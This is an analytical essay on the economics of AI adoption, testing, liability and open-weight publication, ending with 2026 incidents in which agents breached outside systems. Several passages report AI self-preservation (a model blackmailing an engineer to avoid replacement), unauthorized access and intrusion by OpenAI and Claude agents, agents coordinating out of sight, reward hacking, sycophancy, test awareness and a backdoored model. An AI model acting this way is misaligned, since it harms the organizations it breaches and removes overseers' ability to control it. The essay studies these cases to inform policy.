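Adoption speeds up over time because the same fall in the probability of a disaster matters more when that probability is already low. A fall from 4 to 2 per cent halves the expected damage, which makes AI worthwhile in sectors where the possible damage is much larger, whereas a fall from 20 to 18 per cent makes little difference. In the slower case, half of the sectors adopt AI over 17 years and the other half within the next 8.

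These dates depend on rough inputs. The 20 per cent is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and the 20 years is an assumption. The long initial delay also comes from assuming that AI is initially no better than what it replaces. With the same figures, a sector with the lowest damage should adopt AI immediately if AI makes it more than 25 per cent more productive.

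### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

If AI improves by 3.8 per cent a year rather than 2.6 per cent, it overtakes the old technology sooner, so the first sectors should adopt it earlier. From about year 22, however, fewer sectors should be using the faster-improving AI, and it reaches full adoption 16 years later.

One reason is that damage in the model grows with AI's capabilities, since a better language model can write more convincing disinformation. Suppose that AI would do damage worth three times a sector's output. If the sector cannot stop using AI, its net loss is twice its output every year, and this loss grows as fast as AI improves. The present value of the loss is 143 times one year's output if AI improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and 1,000 times if it improves by 3.8 per cent. Losing the old technology's output adds another 50. The expected loss from using AI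 for the first year is therefore about one year's output in the slower case and more than five years' output in the faster one.

Faster progress also reduces the share of AI's value lost by delaying adoption. When AI improves almost as fast as the planner discounts the future, most of its value lies decades ahead, so she loses little of it by starting a few years later.

The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than what AI produces. The planner would eventually want AI in those sectors even after a disaster, so it should adopt AI faster when progress is faster. Acemoglu and Lensman add that any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

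Private companies adopt AI too early in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. In one version, a company's own loss is the square root of the damage to society, so damage of four times output costs the company twice its output. All sectors then adopt AI by about year 30 instead of year 43, or year 40 instead of year 59. A tax can correct this, but it would have to be large, starting at about 71 per cent of output for the sector in this example in the slower case. In this version the government could charge every sector the same rate, adjusted over time, because the sectors that do the most damage to society also cost their own companies the most. If companies' losses did not rise with the damage to society, the government would need a different rate for each sector, because a single rate cannot change the order in which sectors adopt.

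A simpler policy is to let sectors where AI could do little damage adopt it as they choose, and bar the others from using it until a set date. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) gives the example of keeping AI out of nuclear plants until other industries have shown that people can control it.

### If information comes only with use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, Gans (2024) instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI.

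In an invented example, using AI across the whole economy would bring benefits of $100 billion in each period. There is a 35 per cent chance that AI is harmful, in which case it would also cause $300 billion of damage in each period. The expected net loss is $5 billion a period, so a planner who could not learn whether AI is harmful would not adopt it. For simplicity, she does not discount the second period.

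Suppose she waits for a period of research that has an even chance of exposing the harm if it exists. If the research finds nothing, she adopts AI everywhere in the second period. Waiting is then worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 0.5 × 200 = $30 billion. Any use in the meantime would lower this value, since AI loses money on average.

Now suppose that only use can reveal the harm and that nobody can undo adoption. If a share s of the economy adopts AI now, and the rest follows if no harm appears, the plan is worth −5 + 65s − 70s². A larger s gives the planner a better chance of finding the harm in time to protect the rest of the economy, but leaves more of the economy stuck with AI if it is harmful. The best share is about 46 per cent, which makes the plan worth about 10.

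| | Adoption is irreversible | Adoption is reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by waiting | Wait (30) | Wait (30) |
| Learning by doing | Adopt in 46% of the economy (10) | Adopt everywhere (60) |

The planner's belief is the same in all four cases. If she can learn by waiting, she should delay. If she can learn only by using AI, she should adopt it everywhere if she can undo that, and run a trial if she can't.

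An irreversible trial is worthwhile only for a limited range of beliefs about the chance that AI is harmful. If that chance were 25 per cent, AI would look worthwhile on average, and a planner who could not learn would adopt it everywhere at once. A planner who expected to learn more should limit adoption to 75 per cent in the first period. If the chance of harm were above about 38 per cent, even the best irreversible trial would have a negative expected payoff. The limit rises to 50 per cent if adoption is reversible. Gans's January 2024 draft gives higher limits, but they do not follow from the payoffs it assumes.

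In Gans's model, the trial has to cover as much as 46 per cent of the economy because each extra percentage point of use adds the same chance of discovering the harm. If a trial in 5 per cent of the economy had an even chance of exposing the harm, it would be worth 28, almost as much as waiting for research, and it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of harm was no more than 48 per cent. As with the oil wells and the wild tract, the answer depends on how much people can learn from a small trial.

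Gans argues that laboratories can detect the direct effects of AI but not how society adjusts to it. For example, AI may at first discourage students by making it harder to assess them, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans accepts that the consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse, but he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

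### Testing and liability

Both models have a single planner. In practice the developer decides whether to test and release an AI system, and may see the risks differently from everyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that neither requiring regulatory approval nor requiring testing is enough. If tests are cheap, requiring them and holding developers liable for harm comes close to the best outcome, even if a developer cannot pay for all of it.

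In a new version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) conclude that liability fails if developers are more optimistic than society. Suppose a model would bring its developer $100 million, and society expects it to cause $150 million of harm but the developer expects only $50 million. Even if the developer must pay for all the harm, it still expects to gain $50 million and releases the model. The regulator could instead tax the expected harm, but it would need to know the developer's beliefs to set the right tax, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

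In their solution, the regulator either permits release or requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to approve the model or withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs. They point out that more than 50 financial regulators run programs of this kind, and that regulators also test driverless cars in controlled environments. Regulators sometimes end such trials. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of the taxi company Cruise, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up the taxi business in December 2024.

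In this model, the regulator learns more from the first few users than from later ones, so some trial of a risky AI system is always worthwhile, provided that trials have no fixed cost and the regulator can withdraw the system afterward. Guerreiro and colleagues represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which rules out trials altogether. This assumption seems too strong. In the invented example, a trial is worthwhile even though participants cannot stop using AI, because the rest of the economy can still choose whether to use it.

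*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, considers a regulator who does not know what the developer will learn, or how quickly. The rule with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns, is a sandbox with a hard limit, inside which the developer pays no extra tax for continuing. The developer can respond freely to good or bad news up to the limit, which contains the damage if the developer learns nothing. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the best limits change over time. This makes the rule a form of adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a technology may be scaled up in each period, revised as information arrives.

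Bryan and Teodoridis prefer liability after the fact, and would restrict AI in advance only when harms are specific, foreseeable and preventable. They worry that early rules can also be irreversible. In the 1950s researchers were studying dozens of types of nuclear reactor, but by 1962 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for proven designs. Light water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising type for efficiency or safety.

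Liability works well only if developers estimate the harm correctly, and approval works well only if regulators know what to look for. Bryan and Teodoridis note that the European Union's first draft of its AI law, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without mentioning large language models. Regulators need to know less in advance to run a limited trial than to write a list of forbidden uses, because they can wait for the results before deciding, but they still have to choose what the trial will measure.

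### Why a company might run a pilot and wait

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three options for a company deciding whether to use AI. The company can deploy AI fully now, at a cost it cannot recover. It can wait a period, see how good AI has become, and then decide. Or it can run a cheap pilot that earns nothing immediately but teaches staff how to use AI, and then decide.

A company that deploys now builds its system around today's AI and may capture only part of later improvements. The table gives Tewari's results for a company that would capture 20 per cent of them.

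| Expected quality of AI next period, compared with today | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 times | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster expected progress makes every option more valuable, but it adds about 0.61 to the value of the pilot and only 0.11 to the value of deploying. The company should therefore start a pilot and postpone the full commitment. If its system could capture 90 per cent of later improvements, deploying now would be worth 0.947 in the second row, and the company should do that instead.

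Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can justify delay, but their reason is that more capable AI could do more damage, whereas Tewari's is that a company's equipment could become outdated. Tewari's figures are illustrations, not estimates, and he works for an investment firm that focuses on AI.

A pilot is worth its cost only if the company learns something that will still be useful with the next generation of AI. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42 per cent of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. Some may have learned a lot and avoided an expensive mistake, and others may have wasted the money.

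Company pilots are also a poor way to learn about harm to the public. A bank that tests a chatbot will measure costs and complaints, but it has little reason to study whether the same technology helps criminals defraud customers of other banks.

### What tests have found, and what only use has found

Developers have learned much about their models before releasing them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the AI company Anthropic tested the model in a fictional office where an engineer was about to replace it. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal an affair. Anthropic also could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. These findings fit Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that people can recognize many misuses without widespread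 adoption.

Other harms appeared only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI had run a trial with a small number of users, who liked the new version. Some expert testers had said its behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. The trial missed the problem because it did not measure flattery, and a larger trial with the same measurements would probably have missed it too.

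Some harms take a long time to appear or depend on who is using the model. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. The hackers had divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and claimed to be doing security tests. Tests before release can measure how well a model hacks, but they are less useful for predicting who will use it and how.

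These examples suggest that tests are better at finding dangerous abilities, and that use is better at revealing what happens when many people rely on a model for months. But the public may never hear of a fault that a developer finds and fixes before release, so the known cases probably exaggerate how much people learn only from use. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, which the economic models do not account for. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested.

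Developers can also combine the two kinds of learning by releasing a model to a limited group first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only restricted access to its model Claude Mythos, under the name Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues describe this as the kind of limited trial their theory predicts, and say many people found the idea implausible when they first presented it. A restricted release can show how a model behaves with the chosen users. It shows less about teenagers who talk to a chatbot every night, or about criminals, because neither group is likely to have access.

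### How easily companies have withdrawn AI

Companies can withdraw a model from their own service quickly. OpenAI began to remove the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after releasing it and finished about a day later. It was harder to take away a model that people had grown used to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

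Withdrawal can also be slow when a company's business depends on the harmful use. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with them in November 2025, more than a year after a mother sued the company over her son's death. Schools have found it difficult to keep AI out. New York City's public schools banned ChatGPT in January 2023 and dropped the ban four months later.

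Some companies have reversed decisions about AI with little difficulty. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 job cuts that it had planned after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The change would have been harder to undo years later, once the staff had left and nobody remembered how to do the work.

In the invented example, the best first step depends heavily on the share of users who could stop using AI. When none could stop, the best first step was to adopt AI in 46 per cent of the economy, which was worth 10. If half could stop, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, the best first step would be 93 per cent, worth 25. So under learning by doing, a planner should care as much about keeping adoption reversible as about how likely the harm is. For example, she could require hospitals and banks to keep enough trained staff to work without AI.

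Withdrawing a model does not undo the harm it has already caused, such as a death or the theft of data. A company can withdraw a model only if it still controls every copy.

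## Publishing the weights of an AI model

A developer gives up control of an AI model when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned during training. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, alter it and run it on their own machines. Of all decisions about AI, this one is closest to the 1974 model of the wild tract. Publishing corresponds to developing the land because nobody can recall the copies, while withholding corresponds to preserving it because the developer can still publish later.

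### What a developer can no longer do

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private and sell access through their own servers. This lets them watch for misuse, ban users, improve their safeguards when someone finds a way around them, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. Developers lose these options permanently when they publish the weights. Some protection remains in the model, such as its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often remove it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times.

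A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also narrow or end access to it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to chosen organizations, and two versions of Mythos had gone offline by August 2026, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). Server access therefore lets the developer learn from use in a reversible trial, but the trial does not show what people will do with a model once they can alter it.

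Publication can be irreversible without doing much harm at first. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run its open-weight model Kimi K3. Few criminals have that much hardware. However, copies will still exist when cheaper machines can run them, so the decision becomes irreversible on the day of publication.

### When others will publish anyway

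Only the owner of the wild tract could flood it. An AI developer has rivals, so it can withhold its model's weights to keep its options open while a rival irreversibly publishes the weights of a similar model.

The worked example from the first section shows what this does to the option if publishing takes the place of developing the land. Publishing now is worth 38, and waiting for the news is worth 60. Let k be the probability that a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. If the rival does, the public gets the good or the bad outcome whatever the first developer decides, which is worth 28 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

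60 − 32k

The quasi-option value falls from 32 to 32 × (1 − k). Publishing now is still worth 38, so the developer should wait only if k is below about 69 per cent.

This reasoning can be self-fulfilling. If two developers both wait, the result is worth 60. But if each is nearly certain the other will publish, both should publish at once, and the result is worth 38.

The probability k depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its index of general capability, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag in hacking ability was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch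 AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability.

AISI measured the lag by finding which older closed model an open-weight model matched. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

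These lags may not last. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A joint British and American test, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws but far behind the leading American models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but that poor hosting of open-weight models by outside companies may exaggerate it in private tests.

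Suppose a rival is equally likely to match the developer in any month, and does so after four months on average. If the developer's tests take two weeks, there is an 11 per cent chance that a rival publishes first, and waiting is worth about 56.5. If the tests take six months, the chance is 78 per cent, and the developer should publish now. Waiting and publishing now are equally good when the tests take about 4.7 months, or about 8.1 months if rivals take seven months on average to catch up. Withholding the weights gives the developer roughly as much time as rivals take to catch up, so it is valuable mainly when the developer can use that time quickly.

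### Who withholding delays

Commey models whom a developer delays by withholding a model's weights. A state agency that wants the model may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on the original's answers, or use a foreign model instead. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have none of these options. Withholding the weights can therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to delay.

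In the model, the developer chooses among four policies:

- keep the model on its own servers
- give selected defenders a head start, then publish
- publish at once with safeguards
- publish at once with few restrictions

Sophisticated adversaries obtain a substitute after a random time averaging 1/λ_S years, and defenders after one averaging 1/λ_D years. Opportunistic attackers, who lack the skill or money for other routes, become more numerous when anyone can download the model. Each policy's score is the benefit of access minus the harm, summed over time with discount rate ρ, minus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses.

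In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to what adversaries can do. Commey's equations then imply that keeping the model on company servers avoids a share ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of the harm sophisticated adversaries would do with it. That share is all of the harm if they can never find a substitute and none if they already have one. Publishing is better if its other effects, including opportunistic misuse and the irreversible cost, have a net benefit larger than the harm avoided by not publishing.

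A head start is useful only if the selected defenders finish protecting their systems before adversaries find a substitute and before publication. The probability of this is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years and 1/μ is the average time defenders need. Commey assumes that they need 4.8 months and that the discount rate is 35 per cent a year. The table applies both formulas to his assumption about adversaries, 12.6 months, and to two shorter times taken from the measured lags.

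| Adversaries' average time to find a substitute | Share of their harm avoided by withholding | Defenders ready in time, 2-week head start | 6-month head start | 1-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months | 27% | 9% | 60% | 70% |
| 7 months | 17% | 9% | 52% | 58% |
| 4 months | 10% | 9% | 43% | 45% |

A two-week head start achieves little, however quickly adversaries catch up, because few defenders can finish in two weeks. If adversaries catch up in four months, extending the head start from six months to a year adds almost nothing. Commey cautions that a measured lag may not match the time a particular adversary needs. An adversary might steal the weights sooner, or take much longer to turn a downloaded model into an attack.

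Under Commey's central assumptions, defenders take 17 months on average to find a substitute, longer than adversaries do. A year after the decision, publication has raised the chance that a defender has the capability by 50 percentage points, and the chance that a sophisticated adversary has it by 39. Opportunistic attackers gain the most, however, so this does not settle whether to publish. In the full version of the analysis, where a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, which scores −1.067. Immediate publication with safeguards scores −1.112, permanent control −1.459, and publication with few restrictions −1.955.

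All of these inputs are assumptions that Commey presents as illustrations. The discount rate has a large effect. Delaying publication by 1.72 years reduces the irreversible cost from 0.38 to 0.21 only because the cost comes later, and this reduction is almost four times the head start's advantage over immediate publication. Commey also cautions against reading the length of the head start as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed.

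He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a head start in 31 per cent, permanent control in 18 per cent and publishing with few restrictions in 7 per cent. These percentages are not probabilities and depend on the ranges he chose. Permanent control was best in 8 per cent of cases with narrower ranges and in 32 per cent with wider ones.

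How often permanent control was best depended more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries found substitutes. It was best in 3 per cent of cases when opportunistic misuse was low and 38 per cent when it was high, compared with 25 per cent when adversaries found substitutes slowly and 13 per cent when they did so quickly. Several studies have carefully measured the lag between open and closed models, but nobody has measured how much harm unskilled attackers would do with a published model.

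The model leaves out quasi-option value. The developer sets the publication date at the start and cannot cancel it if tests reveal a danger, so delay helps only by giving defenders time to prepare and by postponing harm. This understates the case for waiting when tests might change the decision. The model also overstates the case for permanent control. It assumes that, under that policy, opportunistic misuse stays at 4 per cent of its level under unrestricted publication forever, although opportunistic attackers could download a rival developer's AI model as soon as one appeared.

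### The case for publishing

Researchers can study a model more closely when they have its weights, and AISI staff rely on open weights for some safety research. Users can keep their data private and adapt the model to their work. They also know that the developer cannot change or retire their copy, so they value the same irreversibility that worries regulators. OpenAI had not published the weights of GPT-4o, and some users protested when the company replaced it.

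Publication also lowers prices, because any company with servers can offer the model. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that if the government favors closed models, a few companies and officials could decide who gets access to information and services.

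The argument about defence became stronger in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Commercial models refused to analyze the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so the company used GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey points out that a defender could get the same help from a vetted, unpublished model run on its own machines.

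Many of these benefits would remain if publication were delayed. A researcher can study a six-month-old model, and a company can save money with it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American developers publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. A developer that publishes only after rivals have published equally capable models adds little danger, but it also gives users little they could not already get.

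### The case for waiting

Developers do not always know how capable their models are. Z.ai says in its description of *GLM-5.3* that the model's hacking ability developed faster than the company expected. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from further training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, according to Z.ai figures in KIberblick's German report *GLM-5.3* (2026).

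Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, 2026. Two months later, Epoch AI reported that the model could use Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. If a test before publication had found this, Z.ai could have waited until browser makers shipped their updates faster. By October, the finding could help only the defenders. Closed models might have made the same attacks possible, but their developers could have blocked the requests.

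Supporters of open models reply that people can fix the flaws they can see, an argument that Mazin Gilbert, who leads the Agentic AI Foundation, makes in the Cybernews article. It works better for ordinary software, whose users install updates, than for a dangerous ability, because an attacker has no reason to replace a capable copy with a safer one. Defenders can also adapt more slowly than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes the critic Papadatos as saying that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

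Other people can also make a published model more dangerous to its users. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers hid a backdoor in an altered copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. When they ran the copy in a coding tool, it leaked a project's passwords after the backdoor's trigger appeared. Users can check that a file matches the one the developer signed, but the developer cannot correct every altered copy.

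### What developers have done

The table shows, for six models, how long the developer waited between announcing the model and publishing its weights (for GPT-2, the largest version).

| Model | Developer | Announced | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 264 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | July 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 0 |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | 0 |
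| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 2026 | 14 |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use the model to write disinformation. In August 2019, before OpenAI had finished, two computer science graduates published their own version of the full model. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

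A developer can still test a model when the gap is zero days. Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to be as harmful as it could and measured the result. Such a test partly shows what people could do after altering the weights, which server access cannot show. It is also learning by waiting, because OpenAI could run it without publishing anything.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai postponed publication for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. This hold had quasi-option value only if some finding could have led Z.ai to extend it. It also gave defenders a short head start. Defenders who need almost five months on average would have a 9 per cent chance of being ready. If they needed one month, the chance would be about 35 per cent, even if adversaries caught up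 in four months.

Outside testers sometimes evaluate a model only after its weights have been published. In July 2026, for example, AISI said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other models once the weights were public. Testers can still use the results to warn defenders and inform the next release, but they can no longer affect the decision to publish the weights.

Companies may also have reasons to reveal less as a major release approaches. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a developer that can make a cheap, reversible patch or a costly pivot to a new product, and that controls how often it publishes signals about performance and safety. If this control is cheap enough, the developer stops publishing signals when it is close to a decision. It then follows a two-step "release ladder" of patch and pivot. The model predicts that the public will have less information before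 a major change, when outsiders would most want it. The paper covers AI products in general, and its prediction still needs testing against real release records.

### What governments have decided

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting the publication of powerful models or to rule out restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. This left the government able to restrict the publication of future models, but not of models that developers published in the meantime.

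Since then the government has moved toward promoting open-weight models, which its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports. Under a framework from August 2026, developers of closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities are to submit them for voluntary government testing before release. Ramkumar reports that open-weight American models are exempt.

On irreversibility alone, open-weight models need testing before release more than closed models do, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if testing comes too late. Exempting open-weight models adds little risk as long as American ones trail the frontier, and it spares their developers a delay that Chinese competitors might not face. The exemption would be harder to defend if an American developer published the weights of a model with the most advanced hacking abilities.

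Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. China's own rules impose content, data and security duties on public AI services within the country but, as Commey observes, give the government no power to recall copies of model weights held abroad. American limits on chip exports may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they cannot stop a company from publishing weights it has already trained. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that such controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

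## The AI agent incidents of 2026

A developer can switch off a model that it keeps on its own servers, but only once it knows that something is wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI took nine days to discover the problem in one case and almost eight weeks in another. Both cases involved AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by running code, visiting websites and using other software. OpenAI was testing the agents internally when they broke into the systems of outside organizations without being asked to.

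We can use the dates of these incidents to distinguish three speeds: how quickly the first warning signs turn into harm (onset), how quickly the harm spreads once it has begun (escalation), and how soon nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost (the approach to irreversibility). A harm can be slow in one of these senses and fast in another, so a hold that would have worked in May may be useless in July.

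### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, from July 11 to 13. Most of the dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents, although they are supposed to work separately |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
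| Late May | An OpenAI team notices both kinds of activity |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI service |
| July 4 | The service fails under the agents' activity |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents reach the internet again the same day |
| July 11 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 12 | Agents spread to several of Hugging Face's server clusters |
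| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Sixty days passed between the first message and the first command on Hugging Face's servers, but the escalation was fast. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarizes a talk by OpenAI staff, who said the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator control of several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

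Hugging Face noticed the attack much sooner. It reported the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), having detected it earlier that week. OpenAI made the connection almost by accident. According to Willison, it asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some stolen access keys and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI opened a security investigation on July 5, repaired the failed service and then restarted its cybersecurity tests. The people in charge did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in late May, so the interruption did not change the decision to continue testing. A pause has quasi-option value only if new information reaches the people who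 decide whether to end it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to act, but the claim is weak evidence about the next incident because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight about this one.

### The Medicare portal

The second case took longer to become known. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered the internal systems of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance program. The government agency Services Australia runs the site.

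| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 (June 19 in Australia) | The agent enters the portal and reads non-public files |
| August 11 | OpenAI discovers the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI reports it by email to a public inbox at Services Australia |
| September 11 | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
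| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese discusses it publicly in New York |

TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* counts 84 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, and for the other 30 it knew but had not told the Australian government. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". According to documents summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government also lost time because its staff did not begin checking the security flaw until September 14. The flaw therefore presumably stayed open for almost three months to anyone else who found it.

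This breach had almost no lead-up. In the early morning of June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal. Nobody could have spent weeks studying warning signs, as OpenAI could have before the Hugging Face attack. Only a system that stopped the agent within minutes would have helped.

Neither case seems rare. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

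### What people could undo

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how, in one of them, a model published a harmful software package in a public code library. The library's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems.

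| Incident | First warning to breach | Spread | Breach to discovery by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 60 days | Several clusters in under 13 hours | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | Hours at most | One portal | 54 days |
| Anthropic's software package | No warning reported | 15 systems in about an hour | Less than four months |

Most of the damage was reversible. Hugging Face cancelled its stolen keys and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets. Services Australia could repair its portal, and the files the agent saw there contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, not patient records.

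Copied information, by contrast, may be impossible to take back. OpenAI's agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and posted some private test material in a public dataset. Hugging Face can delete the dataset, but not the copies that other people may have made. In Anthropic's most serious incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Telling the company does not make that data secret again.

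The harm from an incident can therefore become irreversible before or after the incident escalates. An intrusion can spread across a whole cluster in hours and still be reversible, because the owner can rebuild the servers. But if the intruder copies even one file, that loss is permanent, even if the intrusion goes no further.

The permanent losses were small partly because the agents, as OpenAI found, attacked Hugging Face mainly to find answers to their test. An intruder with the same access who wanted to delete or sell data could have caused permanent losses within the same 13 hours. These cases therefore don't show that developers usually have days to respond.

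Harm that stays inside the developer's own training process is often easier to undo. In February 2026 Anthropic saw that Mythos Preview, then in training, was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved version.

### When a hold is worth its cost

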